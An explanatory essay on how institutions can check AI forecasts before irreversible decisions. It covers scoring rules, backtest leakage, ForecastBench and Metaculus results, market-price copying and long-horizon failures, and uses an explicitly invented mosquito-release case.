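# Verifying AI Forecasts Before Irreversible High-Stakes Decisions

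## AI forecasts, verification and irreversible decisions

An AI forecast is a machine-learning system's prediction, such as the probability of an event, a range for some quantity, or a map of next week's weather. Governments and companies have long used forecasts from human experts and physical models. AI systems now produce them in minutes for a few dollars, and the best systems score about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve soon, as Harford reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

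The obvious way to verify a forecast is to wait for the outcome, but an institution that has to act sooner must judge how far to trust the forecast by other means. The difficulty is greatest when the action is irreversible.

### Three kinds of AI forecast

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical forecasting, which fits a mathematical model to tables of data or to simulations, from judgmental forecasting, which weighs unstructured text such as news articles and scientific reports. AI forecasters are systems that do judgmental forecasting by using language models to research a question and return a probability or a range.

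In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander described a trial of an AI forecaster in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely the US rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a question) and gone through 16 websites. After five minutes it estimated a 7% chance, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

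The written explanation gave four reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed against them. Under the project's own plan, products are at least five to seven years from market. Many people will not bother with a regular nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. The US does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate. Because of this last reason, the 7% may combine the chance that colds halve with the chance that anyone could show it.

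Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, describe such a system in more detail. Several agents research the same question independently, choosing each search based on the results of the last, and each agent returns a probability. Single runs are unstable because an agent may miss a key fact, start from the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), or produce an outlier by chance. Averaging the runs helps a good deal. Asking a language model to read all the runs and pick the best answer worked less well than averaging because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Alur and colleagues therefore use a supervisor agent to find points of disagreement and run new searches to settle them. A statistical correction then moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models give probabilities that are too close to 50%. For example,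 they may give a 60% probability to an event with a true chance of 85%.

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from past weather and predict the coming days without solving the physical equations. On 1 July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an ensemble of 51 such forecasts, each slightly different. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble outperformed leading physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures, produced forecasts more than ten times faster and used about a thousandth of the energy. According to ECMWF, the first version learned from a reconstruction of global weather between 1979 and 2017 and from the centre's own analyses for 2016 to 2023. It still relied on physics-based methods to assemble observations into a picture of the current atmosphere, which was the starting point for each forecast. A second version replaced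 it in May 2026.

Climate emulators are fast substitutes for full climate models, which take enormous computing power to run. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines emulation as reproducing the behaviour of complex models "via simpler approaches". Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, note that an emulator that learns to copy a climate model will also copy its biases. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) explains that many emulators reproduce the statistics of a climate model's output for a few useful variables, without attempting to simulate the dynamics of the climate.

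A climate emulator's purpose is to describe a climate unlike the one in its training data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point and contrasts it with most machine learning, where a shift away from the training data is an unwelcome exception. Emulators are still rarely used in practice. Schmidt and colleagues reviewed 60 papers that cite ACE2, a prominent emulator, and found two that had used it in a concrete application.

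### What an institution can check

An institution that receives a forecast can examine past outcomes, the model's workings, the reasoning and evidence behind the forecast, and how well the forecast fits other evidence.

The most natural way to check a forecaster is to compare its past forecasts with what happened. Weather services do this every day. Knutti et al. (2017) contrast this with climate projections, which can't be verified repeatedly, so confidence in them has to come from understanding the processes. Alexander's cold forecast is closer to the climate case. FutureSearch can score its system on resolved questions, but those scores are averages, and a system with an excellent average can still be badly wrong on one question, particularly one unlike the rest.

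Checking the workings means looking at the code, the training data and the steps between question and answer. This can reveal things that the final number doesn't show. If, for illustration, the correction that pushes forecasts away from 50% squares the odds, a raw forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) rises modestly to 69%, but a raw forecast of 6.6% falls to 0.5%. For rare events, much of the final answer can therefore come from a formula that the designers fitted to other questions. However, code that works exactly as its designers intended can still produce a wrong forecast.

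A reviewer can read the reasoning behind a single forecast, unlike the inside of a neural network. They can open the 212 sources, see whether they support the claims, and check whether the system understood the question. This catches misread studies and bad base rates. It is much less effective at catching what the system left out, and it rarely shows whether the number is right, because the four reasons given for 7% would be just as convincing for a forecast of 3% or 12%.

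To check the forecast against other evidence, Alexander put the same question to a rival system from the company Preseen, which returned 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), who answered 5–10% depending on how one read the wording. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three could have drawn on the same published material and shared its mistakes.

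None of this amounts to knowing that the forecast is right. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) reserves "verification" for a demonstration of truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. Models of nature are open, because their inputs are incomplete and their assumptions may fail at the next site or in the next decade. When a model's output matches observation, a different model might have matched equally well, or two errors might have cancelled out. Concluding from the match that the model is true is therefore a logical fallacy. In the same way, if someone promises to stay at home if it rains, finding that person at home does not show that it is raining.

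In 1994, Oreskes and colleagues wrote mainly about groundwater and geochemistry, where the stakes included the long-term safety of nuclear waste. They cited a review of five studies that compared earlier groundwater models' predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Oreskes and colleagues added that the same limits no doubt applied to many artificial intelligence models.

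By this standard of verification, nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so the standard cannot separate a good forecast from a poor one. They speak instead of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) reach a similar position in *Building confidence in climate model projections*. Accuracy against observations, agreement between models and support from background knowledge do not guarantee, even together, that a model is adequate for long-term projection, but each gives a reason for trust that further information can strengthen. It seems right to treat AI forecasts the same way, by asking how much a given check should change an institution's trust in a given forecast for a given use.

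Even the outcome does not settle how good a probability forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gives a 7% chance that US colds will halve by 2040, and another gives 1%. If colds do not halve, the first forecaster gave that result a 93% chance and the second gave it 99%. The result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.06.

### What "irreversible" means

Every action is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of Jones, who spends an afternoon playing tennis and can never get back the hours that might have gone to work. This definition is too broad to help a government, and writers on the environment mean something narrower. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word.

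For most decisions, irreversibility depends on how much reversal would cost. People can replant a felled forest, though slowly and at great expense, but they cannot bring back a dead patient. Sunstein suggests that such cases may lie on a continuum, and that we should ask what reversal would cost. Economists also call spending irreversible when nobody can recover it, as with an advertising budget. An investor who commits such money loses the chance to wait for better information, which economists call option value. Irreversibility alone is no reason for alarm, since even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent.

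The timescale matters as much as the cost. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of these terms and found that about three quarters never defined them. It distinguishes categorical irreversibility, where return is impossible, as with extinction, from relative irreversibility, where return takes too long to matter to the people concerned. The IPCC's current definition is relative, since it counts a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". The choice of that timescale is partly ethical. Ice sheets may regrow over geological time, but, as Buhr and colleagues note, calling their loss reversible for that reason treats the species that die out in the meantime as dispensable.

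For practical purposes, an action is irreversible to the extent that nobody could restore the earlier state within a stated time at a bearable cost. An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful, since a government may be unable to recall something that turns out to be harmless.

Doing nothing can be irreversible by the same test, most plainly when a delay leads to deaths. In Sunstein's example, cutting fossil fuels slows climate change but may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own, and the money spent on the switch cannot be recovered. Sunstein therefore prefers the plural, "irreversibilities".

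### Informing a decision and justifying one

A forecast informs a decision if some other number would have led to a different choice, but only justifies it if decision-makers chose first and then used the number to defend their choice. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, made a related distinction at a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). She said prediction should "take me up to the point of decision", after which human judgment and responsibility should take over.

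Oreskes and colleagues saw models being used for justification in work on nuclear waste, where one group defined the first step in validating its models as developing a strategy to demonstrate compliance with regulations. They advise scientists to be suspicious when anyone asks for a model to confirm a predetermined result.

A motive to accept a forecast does not make it wrong, but it can lead officials to select the forecast they prefer. An AI forecast costs $8 a run, and Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable, so an official could ask a question twenty ways for $160 and show the minister the most convenient answer. Few people would commission twenty panels of human superforecasters, because each takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The audience may not question the AI's answer, since Alexander expects people who would scoff at an oddly precise "11%" from a human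 expert to accept it readily from a machine.

Motives can also lead people to reject a forecast. Alexander asked both systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, a cause in which his movement had invested heavily, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside the range that AI forecasters handle well. He may be right, since there is little data on how they do with long-term and very unusual events. But he had not raised this objection to the 7% forecast for colds in 2040, and he admitted that rejecting the first forecast to challenge his worldview was "a bad look".

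### An invented case: the mosquito release

The following case is invented, including its biology. A group of African governments can release mosquitoes carrying a genetic change that spreads by itself through the wild population and stops the insects from transmitting malaria. Once the change has spread, no one can remove it. The governments ask an AI forecaster how likely the release is to cause severe, lasting ecological harm, and it answers 0.5%. Such harm might take decades to become apparent.

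There were an estimated 282 million malaria cases worldwide in 2024, nine million more than the year before, and Africa accounted for 95% of malaria deaths, according to *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (allAfrica, 2026). The Democratic Republic of Congo alone recorded 29,938 malaria deaths in 2025 (Boechat, *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025*, 2026). If the hypothetical release prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 3,000 more people dying there.

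Either choice has irreversible consequences. If the governments wait a year, they can still release the mosquitoes, but more people will have died. If they release them now, they cannot reverse the decision. A health minister who has promised action will want to believe the 0.5% forecast, and a campaigner against genetic engineering will want to dismiss it. Neither can settle the argument by waiting for the outcome, because only a release would produce it. The forecaster's makers can offer a long record on elections, prices and other settled questions, but none of these involved a genetic change spreading through a wild species.

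## Calibration and track records

The mosquito forecaster's makers can offer a record of questions whose outcomes are known, with the probability the system gave each one beforehand. The usual measure of skill on such a record is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it equals (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event 7% scores 0.865 if it happens and 0.005 if it doesn't. The score for the whole record is the average across questions. Lower scores are better, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

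A forecaster minimizes its expected Brier score by reporting an event's true probability. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², or q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) points out that accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, lacks this property. A forecaster who reports 99% for every event with a 60% chance has the same accuracy as one who reports 60%.

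### Calibration and discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the average Brier score into parts, and work on language models such as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) still cites it. Put all the forecasts of 10% in one group, all the forecasts of 20% in another, and so on. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

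Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability stated for a group of questions and the frequency of events in that group, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, b, averaged the same way. It is large when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

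Three hypothetical forecasters estimate the probability of the same 100 events, 10 of which happen. The first gives every event a 10% chance. The second gives 20 events a 40% chance, and 8 of them happen. It gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 2 of them happen. The third differs from the second only in giving those 20 events a 60% chance.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
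|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 40% on 20, 2.5% on 80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| 60% on 20, 2.5% on 80 | 0.008 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0755 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second's forecasts give a reason to treat one question differently from another. The third forecaster's probabilities are too extreme, but it still outperforms the first.

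Paleka and colleagues describe a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks badly calibrated because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%. The second forecaster's Brier score is still better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

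Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because base-rate uncertainty differs between sets. On questions where half the events happen, 0.08 is an excellent score. Where only 5% happen, anyone who knows the base rate can score 0.0475 by forecasting 5% every time. A vendor's Brier score therefore means little without the questions used to calculate it.

Good calibration over a whole record can hide errors in part of it. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

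### Small probabilities

Suppose the true chance of severe ecological harm from the mosquito release is 5%, ten times the forecast of 0.5%. This error adds (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002, to the expected Brier score. Forecasting 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, about five times as much. For a government deciding on the release, the first error is surely worse.

In a large test, improvement on rare events can therefore be hard to see in the average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on rare events who does moderately well on the 50% questions scores about 0.1 and ranks higher.

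The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is more sensitive here. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Saying 0.5% when the true probability is 5% lowers the expected score by about 0.07, while saying 50% when the true probability is 60% lowers it by 0.02, so the order of the two errors is reversed.

Even the logarithmic score can't penalize a forecaster for underestimating the chance of rare events until one of them happens. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.5% scores 2.3 points worse than one who says 5% if it happens, but 0.05 points better if it doesn't. Over 20 independent questions of this kind, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, and the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten then has the better record on either score.

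Mistakes in recording outcomes also distort measured calibration. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for outcomes determined by an AI search tool. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, events that truly have a 0.5% chance will appear to happen about 1.5% of the time, so a correct forecast of 0.5% will look three times too low.

If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its probability p in each case is about 3/n. This limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no events, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. At that value, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The limit is therefore about 5% after 60 cases without an event and 1% after 300. A limit of 0.5% takes about 600 cases, or about 950 if one event occurs.

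Those cases have to be comparable. For the mosquito release, that would mean other releases of self-spreading genetic changes, followed long enough for any harm to appear, and the forecaster's record contains none. The forecaster's developers might instead offer 600 unrelated questions on which it gave a probability of 0.5%. Suppose that 540 of these were about events that could not happen and the other 60 were about events with a true chance of 5%. The expected number of events is three, the same as if all 600 had a 0.5% chance. The forecasts would look perfectly calibrated as a group, even though the forecaster understated the risk by a factor of ten on the 60 questions where the event was possible.

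The cases also have to be independent, and questions about the same period rarely are. Many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election, and Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly everything. Six hundred questions that share a few such causes provide much less evidence about calibration than 600 independent questions would.

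### Testing on past questions

Outcomes take time, so developers often run a backtest. They restrict the system to information from before some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. Paleka and colleagues found several ways for the answers to leak into these tests.

When a test includes only questions that have already settled, the choice of questions can reveal some of the answers. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system given the test date, 2025, can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a "yes" could not have settled yet. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early and needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had settled.

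Questions that developers write afterwards from news reports have a different flaw. Newspapers seldom report that nothing happened, so the fact that a question was written can hint at its answer. One such dataset included a question about a body turning up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which few people would have thought to ask in advance. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

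Search engines also leak later information, because they rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although the date acquired its strong political meaning only in January 2021. Some pages also carry the wrong date. One page dated January 2024 highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee did not announce until October of that year.

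A language model's training data may also include information about events after its official cutoff, the date when that data supposedly ends. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their November meeting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

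They also say they have no proof that correcting for such leaks would weaken the published claims about AI forecasters. But even small leaks could matter. On past questions, Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, where lower is better. A system only as good as the superforecasters would have gained that much by knowing the answers to 3% of the questions. Alur and colleagues measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

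Live questions avoid these problems, because the forecaster answers before anyone knows the outcome. For the test to be fully convincing, the organisers should also register the questions, the scoring rule and the version of the system in advance, and count every forecast so that nobody can leave out the failures. Testers have to wait for the outcomes, which favours questions that settle soon.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

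ForecastBench is a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes how it works. Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

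The human and AI forecasters answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, it uses the market's error to measure difficulty. In October 2025, superforecasters led with an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected the best language model to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

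In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before.

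A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, because a small or noisy sample can also produce one. The human sample here is small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that it consists of 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had settled by August 2026.

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, provides a more recent comparison with humans. Professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same live questions, and the organisers hide the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935).

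| Round | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A lead of 0.26 is tiny, like giving 60.16% rather than 60% to something that happens. But the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so a modest lead for either side would also fit the data. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

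*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best humans. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treated it as established that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. AI forecasters seem to be about as good as the best humans on questions that settle within months.

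### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the ForecastBench result later in July. The company's *Not So Fast* first objects that AI developers can keep improving their systems while the human baseline stays fixed. The superforecasters' score comes from a single session in 2024, in which they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

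The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged some of this. It said that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. That would update the baseline, but Good Judgment fears that if the round repeats the old format, the new baseline will just become outdated in the same way.

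Dominus checked one part of the extrapolation, whether the humans had an unusual mix of easy and hard market questions. Correcting for the mix moved their score by only 0.0006. However, comparing leaderboards from different dates can mislead. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The index depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had become harder.

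The second objection is about the choice of questions. The institute values market questions because they often call for judgement about novel events. Good Judgment replies that some of the institute's examples, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are about things anyone can look up in a database. Good Judgment's own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are sparse.

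The benchmark's composition supports this complaint. In an early pool of 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict. Only 98 were about the environment or energy, and more than half of those came from a database of statistics. The African governments would learn very little about a system's skill at ecological forecasting from an excellent score on this pool. The institute planned to update its dataset questions in the fall of 2026 and to add questions that require a range instead of a yes-or-no probability.

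In a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters had warned months earlier that, with many AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by luck. A system can also improve its odds of coming first by gambling. In 2024, it could have treated one result of the US election as certain and based all its forecasts for 2025 on it. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a system fails half the time, but has a much better chance of ranking first than one that reports its actual probability estimates. A buyer who picks the top-ranked system may therefore be choosing one that got there by luck.

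Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, where professionals had until then beaten bots "by a large margin". The two rounds of 2026 have made that argument outdated.

### Forecasts that follow market prices

The third objection matters most to anyone who wants to use an AI forecaster on a new question. In its main tournament, ForecastBench shows systems the current market price for each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had largely copied these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. According to Good Judgment, nobody had explored whether the newer top systems forecast independently or just process market prices more elaborately.

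The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI forecaster did about as well as the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters held at a 100% chance of a cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI forecaster dipped below 90% for a time. The test was small because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year.

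In August 2026 Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries on ForecastBench beat the market. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test is harder than a comparison with the price that the systems saw, which is how Dominus describes it. ForecastBench measures difficulty by the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so a system that copied the price in its prompt would also tend to lose.

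Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than copying the older price would have. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both clearly did better. Without the correction for multiple tests, both also beat the later price, Cassi's system by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that omitting the correction is fair because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. This argument is weaker for Cassi's system than for the superforecasters, because the system drew attention by topping the same leaderboard and may have been singled out partly through luck.

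Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports a bleaker result. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading language models added almost no information to the market price, and larger models did not add more. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one human round available. The comparison is fair because they had also seen the prices, but it relies on the same small set of human forecasts from 2024.

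Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides more recent evidence that skilled humans can improve on a market. On the day before the US midterm elections, the company's forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 across 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. These are the company's own figures, and about two-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%.

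Anyone who wants the best available probability should want the forecaster to look at market prices, and a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. But no market has priced the mosquito release, so the system would have to forecast it without that help. The institute ran its own baseline models on the same market questions with and without the price, and Dominus compared the results on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. They had no search tools or news, so a full AI forecaster should score higher without the price than they did. The governments would still want to see its record on questions where there was no market price or human forecast to copy.

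## Whether a good record carries over to extremes and distant futures

When a developer offers a record of settled questions as a reason to trust a new forecast, the argument has two premises:

1. The system has forecast settled questions accurately.
2. The new question is like the settled ones in the ways that affect accuracy.

Live tests now support the first premise for questions that settle within months, but they can't support the second, which depends on the new question. The governments considering the mosquito release are asking about an extreme outcome, possibly decades away, in conditions that the release would create. Researchers have tested how much such differences matter by using cases whose outcomes they already know or can quickly learn.

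### Language models at long horizons

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, needed long-range questions that could be answered quickly, so they took them from Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival empires over many turns. They had computer players compete, wrote a report of each game's position partway through, and asked language models to forecast the state of the game at seven later points. The games were new, so their outcomes could not have been in any model's training data.

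Each yes-or-no question was paired with a question about an amount. A pair might cover whether the Romans would have a larger treasury at turn 180 than at turn 60, and how large the treasury would be. For amounts, each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The true amount should exceed a well-calibrated 90th percentile one time in ten.

Merrill and colleagues then compared accuracy with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many standard benchmarks. They used rank correlation, which is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse. Across 28 models, the correlation for forecasts of amounts was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. An institution that picked the most capable model because such models did best on near-term questions would have tended to get worse long-term forecasts.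 The evidence for this reversal is not overwhelming, since the 95% interval around −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02.

The errors came from the high estimates. Treasury, territory, population and number of cities often shrank during a game. For these four amounts, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 to −0.57 as the horizon lengthened, while the correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. The more capable models detected growth and projected it further, so their high estimates were much too high when the growth ended. They still did better than the less capable models on the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and on the overall score.

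To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. They gave the models 60 steps of growth as bare numbers and had them forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The more capable models again did worse (−0.62). In a control with linear growth and the same kind of sudden drop, the more capable models did better (+0.61). A break in the trend therefore causes the reversal only when the growth before it is accelerating, because a confident extrapolation then ends up very far from the truth.

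A comparison within one family of models had a similar result. The researchers tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both the larger size and the extra training made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse.

The pattern also appeared in real data:

| Data | Horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
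| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

The measles result is the most informative because the data include both mild and severe seasons, 1,339 in all, counting each state separately. The researchers chose the other three datasets because the trend had broken, so anyone who extended it was bound to do badly. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

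### How yes-or-no scores hid the problem

The more capable models were more accurate on the game's yes-or-no questions (+0.45). They also scored better (+0.50) when the researchers converted the forecasts of the four shrinking amounts into yes-or-no forecasts. Two proper scoring rules therefore ranked the models in opposite orders on the same forecasts.

A yes-or-no score tests a single threshold. The score for amounts, called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

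CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the amount is at most z, y is the actual amount, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two models each give a 20% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases a week, and the actual number is 500. Both get a Brier score of 0.04 on that question. The first spreads its 20% evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 cases, and the second between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The range above 1,000 cases adds about 13 to the first model's CRPS and about 13,000 to the second's.

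The relevant score depends on the decision. A hospital that will open an extra ward if cases exceed 1,000 would decide just as well with the second model. A government that orders medicine in proportion to the 90th percentile would order more than 300 times as much with the second model as with the first.

The mosquito forecast answers a yes-or-no question, but "severe, lasting harm" is an extreme threshold, and ordinary yes-or-no tests reveal little about forecasts at such extremes. Merrill and colleagues recommend testing forecasters at extreme thresholds too. If the 0.5% is wrong, their result doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. It would be too high, for example, if it relied on a model that overestimated how far damage would grow.

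Most of these tests gave the models numbers without saying what the numbers measured. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series moved the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, and naming the data also removed the reversal for house prices. For measles at 20 weeks, one sentence saying that the series described a communicable disease moved the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A reviewer who read this explanation might have wrongly assumed that the forecast accounted for a possible reform.

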